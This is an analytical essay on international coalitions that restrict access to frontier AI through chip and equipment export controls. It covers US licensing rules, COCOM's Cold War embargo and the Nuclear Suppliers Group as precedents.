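# International coalitions to restrict access to frontier AI: chip supply controls, technology transfer and their limits

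## What access restriction means and which supply chain it acts on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build these systems with very large numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of countries control the machines, factories and components needed to make those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in this supply chain to limit what China can buy. It has also negotiated matching limits on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. Some governments and researchers want a more durable arrangement, in which the supplying countries agree on who may have the most advanced AI and on what terms. Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains, moved some way towards this in November 2026. Its members signed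 an accord that commits them to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

Access restriction covers any government measure that keeps a foreign country, or the firms and people in it, from obtaining frontier AI or the means to make it. The usual legal tool is the export control, a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how can go to a foreign country or person. A supplier state is a country whose firms make a controlled input, and a restricted state is a country whose access supplier states limit.

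### From chip design to a running model

The supply chain for a frontier model starts with chip design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia decide what the chip must do and use specialised software to turn that into a blueprint of its circuits. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the design time for a leading chip at a year or more. Designers draw each chip for one particular factory process, so a firm that loses its manufacturer cannot simply take the blueprint to another.

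A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on thin discs of very pure silicon. Machines coat a disc with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it by shining ultraviolet light through a mask, and etch away the exposed material. They repeat this cycle with new layers and patterns, and the whole process takes hundreds of steps. The printing step is called lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the most advanced patterns, and immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the best of the older kind. Fabs buy these tools from other firms, often in other countries, so a government can restrict the tools and the chips separately.

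A processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it and join the parts by advanced packaging. Memory and packaging have constrained AI chip production more than processor manufacturing has. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of its main advanced packaging capacity in 2025, by value, compared with about 12% of advanced processor production. A control on memory may therefore limit the supply of AI chips sooner than a control on processors.

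Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and racks, and operators install these by the thousand in data centres. Developers train models there by using the chips to process vast quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The computing capacity used to train and run models is called compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an estimated 10,000 chips in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly on 25,000 newer ones. IAPS cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. A country that cannot buy the newest chips can therefore still make up some of the difference with older chips or longer runs, though this takes more electricity and time.

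The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

US controls have moved down this chain over four years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces them from chips and tools in 2022, to model weights in a January 2025 rule, to a June 2026 directive that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before offering two of its models to any foreign person. The weights control never took practical effect, because the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule. A November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and extended licensing to chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote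 access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

How long a restriction's effects last depends on which link in the supply chain it acts on. AI chips last only a few years, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, whereas a factory can produce them for many years. Refusing a shipment of chips therefore has only a short-lived effect unless the supplier keeps refusing, while refusing to supply chipmaking machines has effects that a later change of policy cannot quickly reverse.

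### Denial, delay, conditional access and non-proliferation

Under a policy of denial, the suppliers aim to keep the restricted state from obtaining the item at all while the policy lasts. This is the most demanding aim, because smuggling, renting and domestic production all count as failures.

Delay is a more modest aim. The suppliers accept that the restricted state will probably get there and try to make it get there later, so they succeed according to how long their lead lasts and, ideally, how they use it. The historical evidence favours this view. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, cites a study of India's space programme which found that a target country willing to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will eventually reach its own basic capability. Another study he cites calls decoupling in space technology "at best a tool of delay". Chips differ from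 rockets, however, and AI advances quickly, so a few years may be a very long lead, but the suppliers must also keep withholding each new generation of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the continual need for new chips as the source of the suppliers' leverage.

Under conditional access, a supplier uses the restriction to bargain, offering chips or models to those who accept certain rules and refusing to sell if no agreement is reached. The January 2025 rule was partly meant to do this. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, buyers and countries willing to accept certain safety and security measures would receive the most advanced US models and the large chip clusters needed to train them.

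Non-proliferation keeps a technology within a small group of countries and away from all others, including friendly ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the governance researcher Belfield, who sees in the US chip controls the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". This description overstates the controls' reach. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US law required licences for advanced chips to about 40 countries, and for companies with headquarters in China and certain other states wherever they operated. Buyers in most of the world did not need a licence. A true non-proliferation regime would restrict many more countries, giving them a reason to smuggle chips, find training methods that need less compute, or build their own chip industry.

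A coalition can combine these aims, but no single set of rules serves them all equally. If it wants delay, it can stop restricting older chips once they no longer matter. If it wants to trade access for good conduct, it must promise reliable supply to countries that comply, which is hard when some members actually want denial.

### How an export licence works

Under an export control, a sale can still go ahead with permission. In the United States the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by GAO, the congressional audit office, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the application alongside Commerce, and each agency recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure. An approved licence may carry conditions,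 and officials may check the buyer before the decision and after the goods arrive.

An export license application's chances depend largely on the review standard. Under a "presumption of denial" the exporter can expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review the agencies weigh each sale on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the chip must fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delay and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips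 before they leave. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. This is a form of conditional access in which the companies accept the conditions and the Chinese government makes no commitments.

Chip controls are weakest after the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they assume that someone can verify how the buyer uses the chips, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent capacity or pooling weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule addresses renting, at least on paper. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre which gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the capacity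 of roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the H200 rule. Enforcement still relies on the data centre knowing who ultimately owns its customers. GAO also found that the Bureau had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting the other agencies. The Bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

### Why one supplier acting alone tends to fail

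If two countries sell comparable chipmaking machines and only one restricts sales, the restricted state can buy from the other. Export control lawyers call this foreign availability, and US law has required the President to take it into account since 1969. Casey says that a control imposed by one country is less effective in this case but not useless, because removing one seller shrinks the supply and may raise the price. Coordination between countries also helps when no rival product exists, because a controlled item can reach the restricted state by resale through a third country.

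Acting alone also harms the supplier. Foreign competitors take the lost orders, and customers who see the supplier as unreliable start developing substitutes. A 2007 US Defense Department report blamed strict export controls for helping to create foreign competition in the space industry, though other analysts dispute this. The measured loss to the whole economy looks small. A 2000 survey of studies put the direct cost of US export controls between 0.007% and 0.2% of national output, but it treated the longer-term effects on innovation and market position, which are the ones chip firms worry about, as much less certain.

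The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US licensing to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology and so partly substitutes for allies' consent. But Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China without Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

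Countries have coordinated their controls in two main ways. Multilateral control, as specialists now use the term, means a broad standing regime open in principle to any state willing to accept common commitments, with no formally named target. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one example. Plurilateral control means agreement among a few chosen states with closely related interests, often against a named country. COCOM, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War, had "multilateral" in its full name but was plurilateral in this sense.

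The broad form has more legitimacy and covers more sellers, but it is slow and poorly suited to restricting a particular country, which may well be a member. Russia, for example, belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the general regime for arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and compliance with Wassenaar's lists is voluntary. So when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and 37 other countries coordinated their controls outside Wassenaar, without founding a new institution.

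### Rivalry and safety as motives

Two worries lead people to favour restriction. One is military and economic rivalry. The Congressional Research Service describes US policy since 2018 as an effort to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI, slow China's development of competing capabilities, and counter Chinese policies that put commercial technology to military use. The other worry is that frontier AI may cause a catastrophe no matter who builds it, because someone misuses it, for instance to attack critical infrastructure, or because its developers lose control of it.

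A single event can raise concerns about both rivalry and safety. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People concerned with rivalry may see this as Chinese espionage, while those concerned with safety may see it as a widely sold product carrying out a cyber attack. Withholding chips from China would not have prevented the attack, since the attackers used an American model.

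Who belongs in the coalition depends on why it restricts access. If the reason is rivalry, the members are allied supplier states and the rival is excluded. Current controls roughly fit this description. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* attributes the suppliers' participation to shared concern about China and to alliance politics. If the reason is safety, excluding a country with leading developers leaves much of the danger in place, so the coalition has to bind its own members and admit rivals who accept the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accordingly proposes monitoring chip production, and suggests that countries outside the agreement could lose the right to rent chips or use models located in member countries.

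The two regimes also differ in how a restricted state can gain access. Under a safety regime, it could earn access by regulating its own frontier developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* asks why suppliers would export chips to a "compute haven" without such rules. It also concedes that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had no effective rules of this kind when the paper was published in 2025, could resent the limits. Under a rivalry regime, a restricted state can do little to qualify short of ceasing to be a rival, and controls tend to loosen through bargaining over other issues. In July 2025, for example, the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, an exchange unrelated to safety.

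A country might also join a safety coalition, build up a chip industry with the other members' help and then withdraw. Restricting access for both motives at once is probably worse than restricting it for either alone. If a government is told that the restrictions are for safety, but sees no safety measure that would end them, it has little reason to adopt any.

### The objection that AI is a civilian technology

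Many people object to restricting access because AI is mostly not a weapon. GAO notes that the same advanced chips go into AI, communications products, medical devices and weapons. Similarly, a model that helps a military planner can also help a doctor, a teacher or a small manufacturer. Denying a country frontier AI therefore withholds better medicine, education and growth from people who threaten nobody. Earlier export regimes faced this problem with dual-use goods, but few of those goods had so many uses.

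Woodward and Rogoyski argue that firms in a country without advanced models become less productive than foreign competitors and less able to defend themselves against cyber attacks that use AI. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the two models off for everyone, and businesses that had built them into their work stopped mid-task. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. The interruption showed that businesses depended on the models, but it was too short to show much about how years of exclusion would affect a health service or a school system.

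Supporters of restriction reply that controls can spare most civilian use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would leave small-scale and non-AI computing mostly outside any regime. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the January 2025 rule exempted low-volume chip orders, such as those of universities and research organisations. The threshold in the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent several hundred advanced chips without triggering the new licence requirement. This answers the objection for a hospital that wants to run an existing model, but not for a country that wants to train a leading model of its own for civilian purposes. That country would need the same cluster as a military programme, and inspectors could not tell the two uses apart by examining the chips on delivery.

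## COCOM: the Western embargo coalition, 1949 to 1994

Governments tried to separate the civilian and military uses of the same goods long before AI. From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to decide which machines, computers and materials their firms could sell to communist countries. COCOM is the longest-running precedent for a coalition that denies technology to a rival, and people still disagree about whether it worked.

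In the late 1940s some American officials wanted to stop nearly all trade with the Soviet bloc, because they thought a stronger Soviet economy would support a stronger army. US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952, according to Casey. European governments relied more on this trade and preferred a narrow embargo on goods of military importance. Even so, Britain and France took the lead in negotiating a common embargo list with their neighbours. The US government encouraged this because it expected other Europeans to accept a list more readily from the British and French.

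COCOM had seven members when it began work in January 1950 and fifteen by 1953, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for the US Congress. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the same goods as the members but stayed outside to protect their neutrality. They cooperated informally and sometimes unpredictably.

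American aid gave the Europeans a strong reason to join. In 1949 it came to almost $6.3 billion, against about $1.8 billion of trade between Western and Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, the US threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet COCOM lasted another 39 years, so aid cannot fully explain why members cooperated. Casey points to the information they gained, since each government could see what the others were willing to embargo and had less reason to fear that a neighbour was quietly taking its sales.

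### Informal rules and secret lists

COCOM had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Members followed a "gentlemen's agreement" and carried out COCOM's decisions through their own export laws. They kept the committee's existence secret until 1953 and never published its lists, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing national lists. Secrecy let the governments of countries with large communist parties or nervous exporters take part without having to defend the embargo at home. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

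The committee was also small and poor. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a 1984 press report, describes an office in an annex of the US embassy, where the Pentagon had supplied the first photocopier the year before. Few delegates were technical experts, and Japan's had previously been a cultural attaché in Manila.

Members kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. They seldom argued about the munitions and atomic lists. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools, and was divided into Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without the committee's permission. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity, and List III goods as long as they monitored the use and reported the sale.

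All of COCOM's decisions had to be unanimous. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short briefing on the committee, notes that this strengthened the controls when members agreed but let any one of them block action when they did not. The rule also applied to procedure. COCOM minutes record that Britain accepted all but one paragraph of a draft on exceptions and proposed its own wording for that paragraph.

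### How a computer got a licence

In the late 1970s, whether a West German firm could sell a computer to a Soviet factory depended first on COCOM's industrial list, which members revised every three or four years. For the 1979 review, governments submitted proposals at least four months ahead, others replied with counterproposals, and delegates settled the text in two rounds. American technical groups considered an item's military uses, whether communist or neutral countries already made something similar, and whether engineers could learn to build it by taking it apart. The resulting entry described the controlled item by its technical specifications.

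The firm applied to its own government, whose officials compared the computer with the entry. If the machine fell below the specifications, Bonn could decide alone. If it matched a List I entry, Bonn had to refuse the sale or ask COCOM for an exception. Delegates considered such requests once a week and were supposed to answer within 18 days. If they had not decided by then, they had another two weeks, followed by weekly extensions if the applicant agreed.

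Most delays arose in Washington. Several departments reviewed each request, and GAO found that the State Department could give COCOM a recommendation only if all of them agreed. One American agency could therefore hold up a German sale that every other government had accepted. GAO also found that some US officials did not know the deadlines existed. If the computer contained American parts exported under licence, the German firm also needed a US re-export licence.

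If every member approved, the Soviet buyer signed a statement about how it would use the machine. An American official admitted to OTA that these statements might do little, but that "it makes us feel good" to have them. If a member objected, the West German government could in principle declare a national interest and sell anyway. Member governments did this only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it consulted other governments directly.

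OTA published figures for how the committee dealt with exception requests in the mid-1970s:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Refusals never reached 4% of requests, but this rate probably exaggerates how easy a sale was, because firms had little reason to pursue orders they expected a member to veto, and national officials could turn a case down before it reached Paris. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases the committee refused in 1977. It also obtained about half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975, largely because its firms led the world in computers. Other members considered this hypocritical, and French officials suspected that some governments blocked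 a sale only until their own firms could make the product.

Enforcement depended on exporters filing honest applications and on governments examining them. The CIA briefing calls this self-reporting perhaps the greatest limit on COCOM's effectiveness. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, reports that the United States was the only one of the seventeen members to control re-exports, the shipment of goods to another country after the first sale.

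### China, the pipelines and the submarine propellers

During the Korean War the members set up a China Committee, ChinCom, with stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry say ChinCom was meant to punish China for its part in the war, whereas COCOM was meant for a long contest with a superpower. The punishment was hard to sustain after the fighting ended. Britain abandoned the stricter rules in 1957. Once China could buy British goods, the other members had little reason to keep the extra restrictions, and the "China differential" disappeared that year. The United States kept tougher controls on China until the Nixon administration relaxed them, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

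Pipelines caused more serious quarrels. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its firms cancel contracts they had already signed, while Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. OTA concluded that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking.

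Twenty years later the two sides fought over a pipeline between Western Europe and the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) gives the fullest account of the dispute. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and extended them to European firms. Margaret Thatcher, whose government was close to Reagan's, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. The sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union. COCOM had not agreed to these measures, so the dispute is better evidence about American pressure outside the committee than about the committee's rules.

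The Toshiba-Kongsberg case, by contrast, was a plain breach of the rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. According to Galeev and Sastry, the sale got past both governments because Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that COCOM did not control, and Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian share of the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

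A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which were harder for NATO to track. American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. France excused the sales by saying that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that COCOM "did not work very well" anyway.

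Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the steps of the Capitol. According to Marks, a 1988 US law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling in the United States for three years, and barred both firms and Toshiba Machine's parent company from US government contracts for the same period. Galeev and Sastry instead describe a ban on all Toshiba imports, which would have been much harsher. Marks cites an estimate that new equipment for tracking the quieter submarines could have cost the Defense Department as much as $8 billion. Other evasions had helped Soviet missile and aircraft design, but Galeev and Sastry found no other case that drew a strong American response. They think growing US worry about Japanese competition was part of the reason.

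### Shorter lists and the end of the committee

The scandal led members to agree at Versailles in January 1988 to shorten the control lists, lift controls on some less advanced computers and spend more on enforcement, as Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. France and West Germany wanted to loosen the controls further. A European diplomat quoted in *U.S. Turns Focus On COCOM, Allies Seek Fewer Restrictions* argued that technology now became outdated too quickly to stay on a list indefinitely.

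Members cut the lists again after communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, members no longer faced the threat that had brought them together, and many came to see the embargo as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. COCOM had survived frequent disagreement over what to control, but in 1993 its members agreed to dissolve it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later and did not let members veto one another's exports, as COCOM had.

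### Evidence that the embargo delayed the Soviet military

COCOM's effect is hard to measure because no one knows how Soviet weapons would have developed if Western firms had been free to sell. The available evidence consists of expert judgement, estimates of the technological gap and records of what the Soviet Union obtained.

Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He credited the controls with only part of that lead. He was judging his own programme, and Lind and Mastanduno do not report how he reached the estimate.

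Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Defense Department later calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s, and it blamed Soviet acquisition of Western technology. Its figure for the mid-1970s is at least twice Mountain's for 1978. The two estimates may have measured different things, but they differ so much that it is hard to conclude more than that the West led by years and that its lead was shrinking.

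The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a secret version of a study that the agency released that April, used intelligence about Soviet buying and spying to examine what got through the embargo. The agency believed that the Soviets obtained most of the militarily significant technology through espionage and illegal trade. One agent at an American subsidiary abroad supplied nearly $25 million worth of embargoed equipment during the 1970s, along with tens of thousands of pages of technical data.

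Legal sales also helped the Soviet military. Western firms provided more than $1.5 billion of equipment and technology for the Kama truck plant, whose trucks later carried Soviet troops in Afghanistan. An American company legally sold precision grinding machines that made high-quality bearings for missiles. The CIA judged that a few of these machines met all the missile designers' needs sooner than Soviet industry could have. The Nixon administration had allowed the sale, so here the embargo failed because a member chose to make an exception.

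These records show that the embargo leaked and, in some cases, what the leaks were worth. They cannot show how much more the Soviet Union would have bought, or how much earlier, without controls. The CIA acknowledges in its accompanying tables, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, that it did not always know where an item ended up. According to *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, observers at the time agreed that the Soviet effort was massive but disputed how much harm it did.

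The scale of the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology can also support the favourable view of COCOM. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985) reported an American finding that Moscow had budgeted the equivalent of $1.4 billion a year in the 1970s for single examples of Western hardware and for documents. Moscow would have had less need for dummy companies and stolen drawings if it could have ordered equipment openly, with training and spare parts. The embargo probably made many acquisitions slower and more expensive even when it did not prevent them.

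OTA asked officials and business people in West Germany, France and Japan who dealt with COCOM in the late 1970s whether its disappearance would make a difference. The general answer was "yes, but not much." They expected governments to keep controlling arms and to relax controls on industrial goods, but thought sales would still be limited because the Soviet Union had little to export in payment and its bureaucracy put sellers off. OTA called these interviews impressionistic, and the people it spoke to had reasons to want fewer controls. Still, they identified limits on Soviet imports that were unrelated to the embargo.

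### How much the Soviet economy held itself back

The Soviet Union fell behind partly because it made poor use of the technology it did get. Factory managers had little reason to install new processes because they were rewarded for meeting quotas, and installation put those quotas at risk. Industries had few direct links, so a technique that worked in one rarely spread to the next. Soviet archives that Galeev and Sastry describe show a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

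The Soviet chemical industry offers a rough way to separate this weakness from the effects of the embargo, because Western firms sold it equipment and helped it run the plants. If lack of access had been the main problem, Soviet engineers should then have learned to build such plants themselves, but Hanson found that they stayed dependent on foreign suppliers. Managers of one plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. The industry's experience suggests that free trade alone would not have made Soviet civilian industry modern.

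The bearing and propeller machines, by contrast, went to military programmes, which had the best engineers and first claim on materials, and a few machines were enough to improve a weapon. Denial therefore mattered most for production equipment that a well-run military plant could use at once, and less for general industrial technology, which the civilian economy would have absorbed slowly anyway.

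The embargo and the weak Soviet economy also reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag each caused. When Soviet industry could not copy a smuggled machine, it had to smuggle the next one too, and each attempt risked discovery. The embargo made copying harder, because Soviet engineers often had to work from a single machine or a set of drawings without the maker's help. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that by the time the engineers had copied a Western plant, the technology had moved on. Lind and Mastanduno consider the Soviet economy perhaps the most important cause of the gap. The evidence favours this view for civilian industry but is much less clear for weapons.

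### Lind and Mastanduno's lessons

Lind and Mastanduno use this history to warn that American controls on China will probably disappoint their supporters. They argue that the range of controlled goods tends to grow, that the target gets the technology anyway, and that the effort divides allies. Marks reads the record more favourably. He says export controls played a critical role in the Western victory, citing as evidence that Russia after 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. But Soviet planning and Moscow's own choice to trade little with the West could also explain that resemblance. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that COCOM "worked" despite poor enforcement, and they credit cooperation among its members.

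Export controls are said to grow for three reasons: civilian and military industry overlap, governments use the controls to punish unrelated conduct, and politicians gain from accusing officials of weakness. All three affected American policy. A 1976 Pentagon report recommended controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products themselves, which widened what Washington wanted to control. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to restrict personal computers, which by then were on sale almost everywhere.

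COCOM's lists mostly shrank. OTA cites an estimate of 285 embargoed items in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, and 149 in March 1976. Item counts are an imperfect measure, since one entry can cover a whole class of computers, but the CIA briefing also describes a gradual relaxation up to 1979. Additions needed every member's consent, so reluctant members could limit what Washington added. The current chip controls have no such committee, and the United States has widened them repeatedly. In October 2023 it extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The COCOM record therefore suggests that Lind and Mastanduno's warning applies mainly to controls that one government can expand by itself.

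Lind and Mastanduno's claim about access is well supported, but it does not show that the embargo failed. They acknowledge that COCOM worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its aim was narrow, and that controls plausibly helped keep the West ahead. Discipline weakened in the 1970s as members sought more exceptions. Lind and Mastanduno put these in the thousands each year, whereas OTA's figures show between 836 and 1,646 approvals a year from 1974 to 1977. Their pessimism about the present depends more on China, whose firms they consider far better than Soviet ones at absorbing and improving foreign technology.

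COCOM's members quarrelled even though conditions favoured cooperation. They belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of their trade. Conditions are less favourable for a coalition to restrict exports to China, which is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and threatens some suppliers much less directly than others. Still, COCOM lasted twelve years after the pipeline dispute. The worst conflicts arose when Washington tried to enforce measures that the other members had not accepted, and members tolerated considerable friction over the list they had agreed.

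Lind and Mastanduno advise against founding a new COCOM because a formal body would make governments choose openly between the United States and China. Some, perhaps including South Korea, might decline to join, and Washington would then be tempted to punish them. Marks, however, wants a new COCOM with effective enforcement because he thinks U.S. controls alone will not be enough. The original COCOM avoided an open choice by staying informal and secret, which left enforcement weak. A new coalition with inspectors and penalties would need the kind of public commitment that COCOM's members were never willing to make.

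## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: export rules tied to a treaty

In 1975, while COCOM was still keeping advanced computers from the Soviet Union, Soviet diplomats met counterparts from six Western and allied countries in London to agree on rules for selling nuclear equipment. These meetings produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. Casey notes that the NSG targets behaviour, whereas COCOM targeted particular countries. A buyer that accepts inspection can in principle obtain most of what the members sell. This makes the NSG a closer precedent than COCOM for a coalition that wants to offer AI technology with conditions.

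### India's test and the first guidelines

The Group's rules build on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under the IAEA's system of inspections, called safeguards, inspectors compare a country's records of its uranium and plutonium with what they find at its plants.

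Article III.2 of the treaty bars parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. The treaty does not define that phrase, so fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to settle its meaning, with a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, as chair. The Zangger Committee's working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference explains that the list they drew up became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

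In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India, which had never signed the NPT, called the explosion peaceful. The Zangger Committee could not deal with the problem alone, because its job was to interpret the NPT, and France, a major supplier, had not signed it either. France did join the London meetings. Fifteen governments adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for nuclear transfers adopted by the 15-nation Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (1977), and the IAEA published them the following year.

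The Group did almost nothing between 1978 and 1991, according to its official history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Stewart (2025) uses newly released archives in *Finally a functional regime* to argue that the NSG was incomplete until the 1990s, and traces the delay to France. The early guidelines required safeguards on the goods a supplier sold but not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear industry, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor while also running a secret plant of its own.

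Iraq exposed another weakness in the guidelines, which did not cover dual-use goods. Iraq had joined the NPT, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been trying to build a bomb. It had bought dual-use goods and used them to make equipment that the guidelines did cover. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members added a dual-use list, agreed to tell one another about refused sales, and made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply.

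### How the guidelines govern a sale

Suppose a firm wants to sell a coolant pump for a power reactor to a country without nuclear weapons. If the pump was specially designed for the reactor's primary cooling circuit, it is on the trigger list and Part 1 of the guidelines applies. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) sets out the conditions. The exporting government should get a formal promise from the buyer's government not to use the pump to make a nuclear explosive. The two governments should also agree how to protect the plant against theft and sabotage. If the buyer later resells the pump, the new owner must make the same promises.

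The buyer must also have an agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. A country that wants one foreign reactor must open its whole civilian nuclear industry to inspectors, including the parts it built without help. Even then, the exporting government should refuse the sale unless it is satisfied that the item would not contribute to a weapons programme. Members added this principle in 1994 for the rare buyer that has signed the treaty but may not comply with it.

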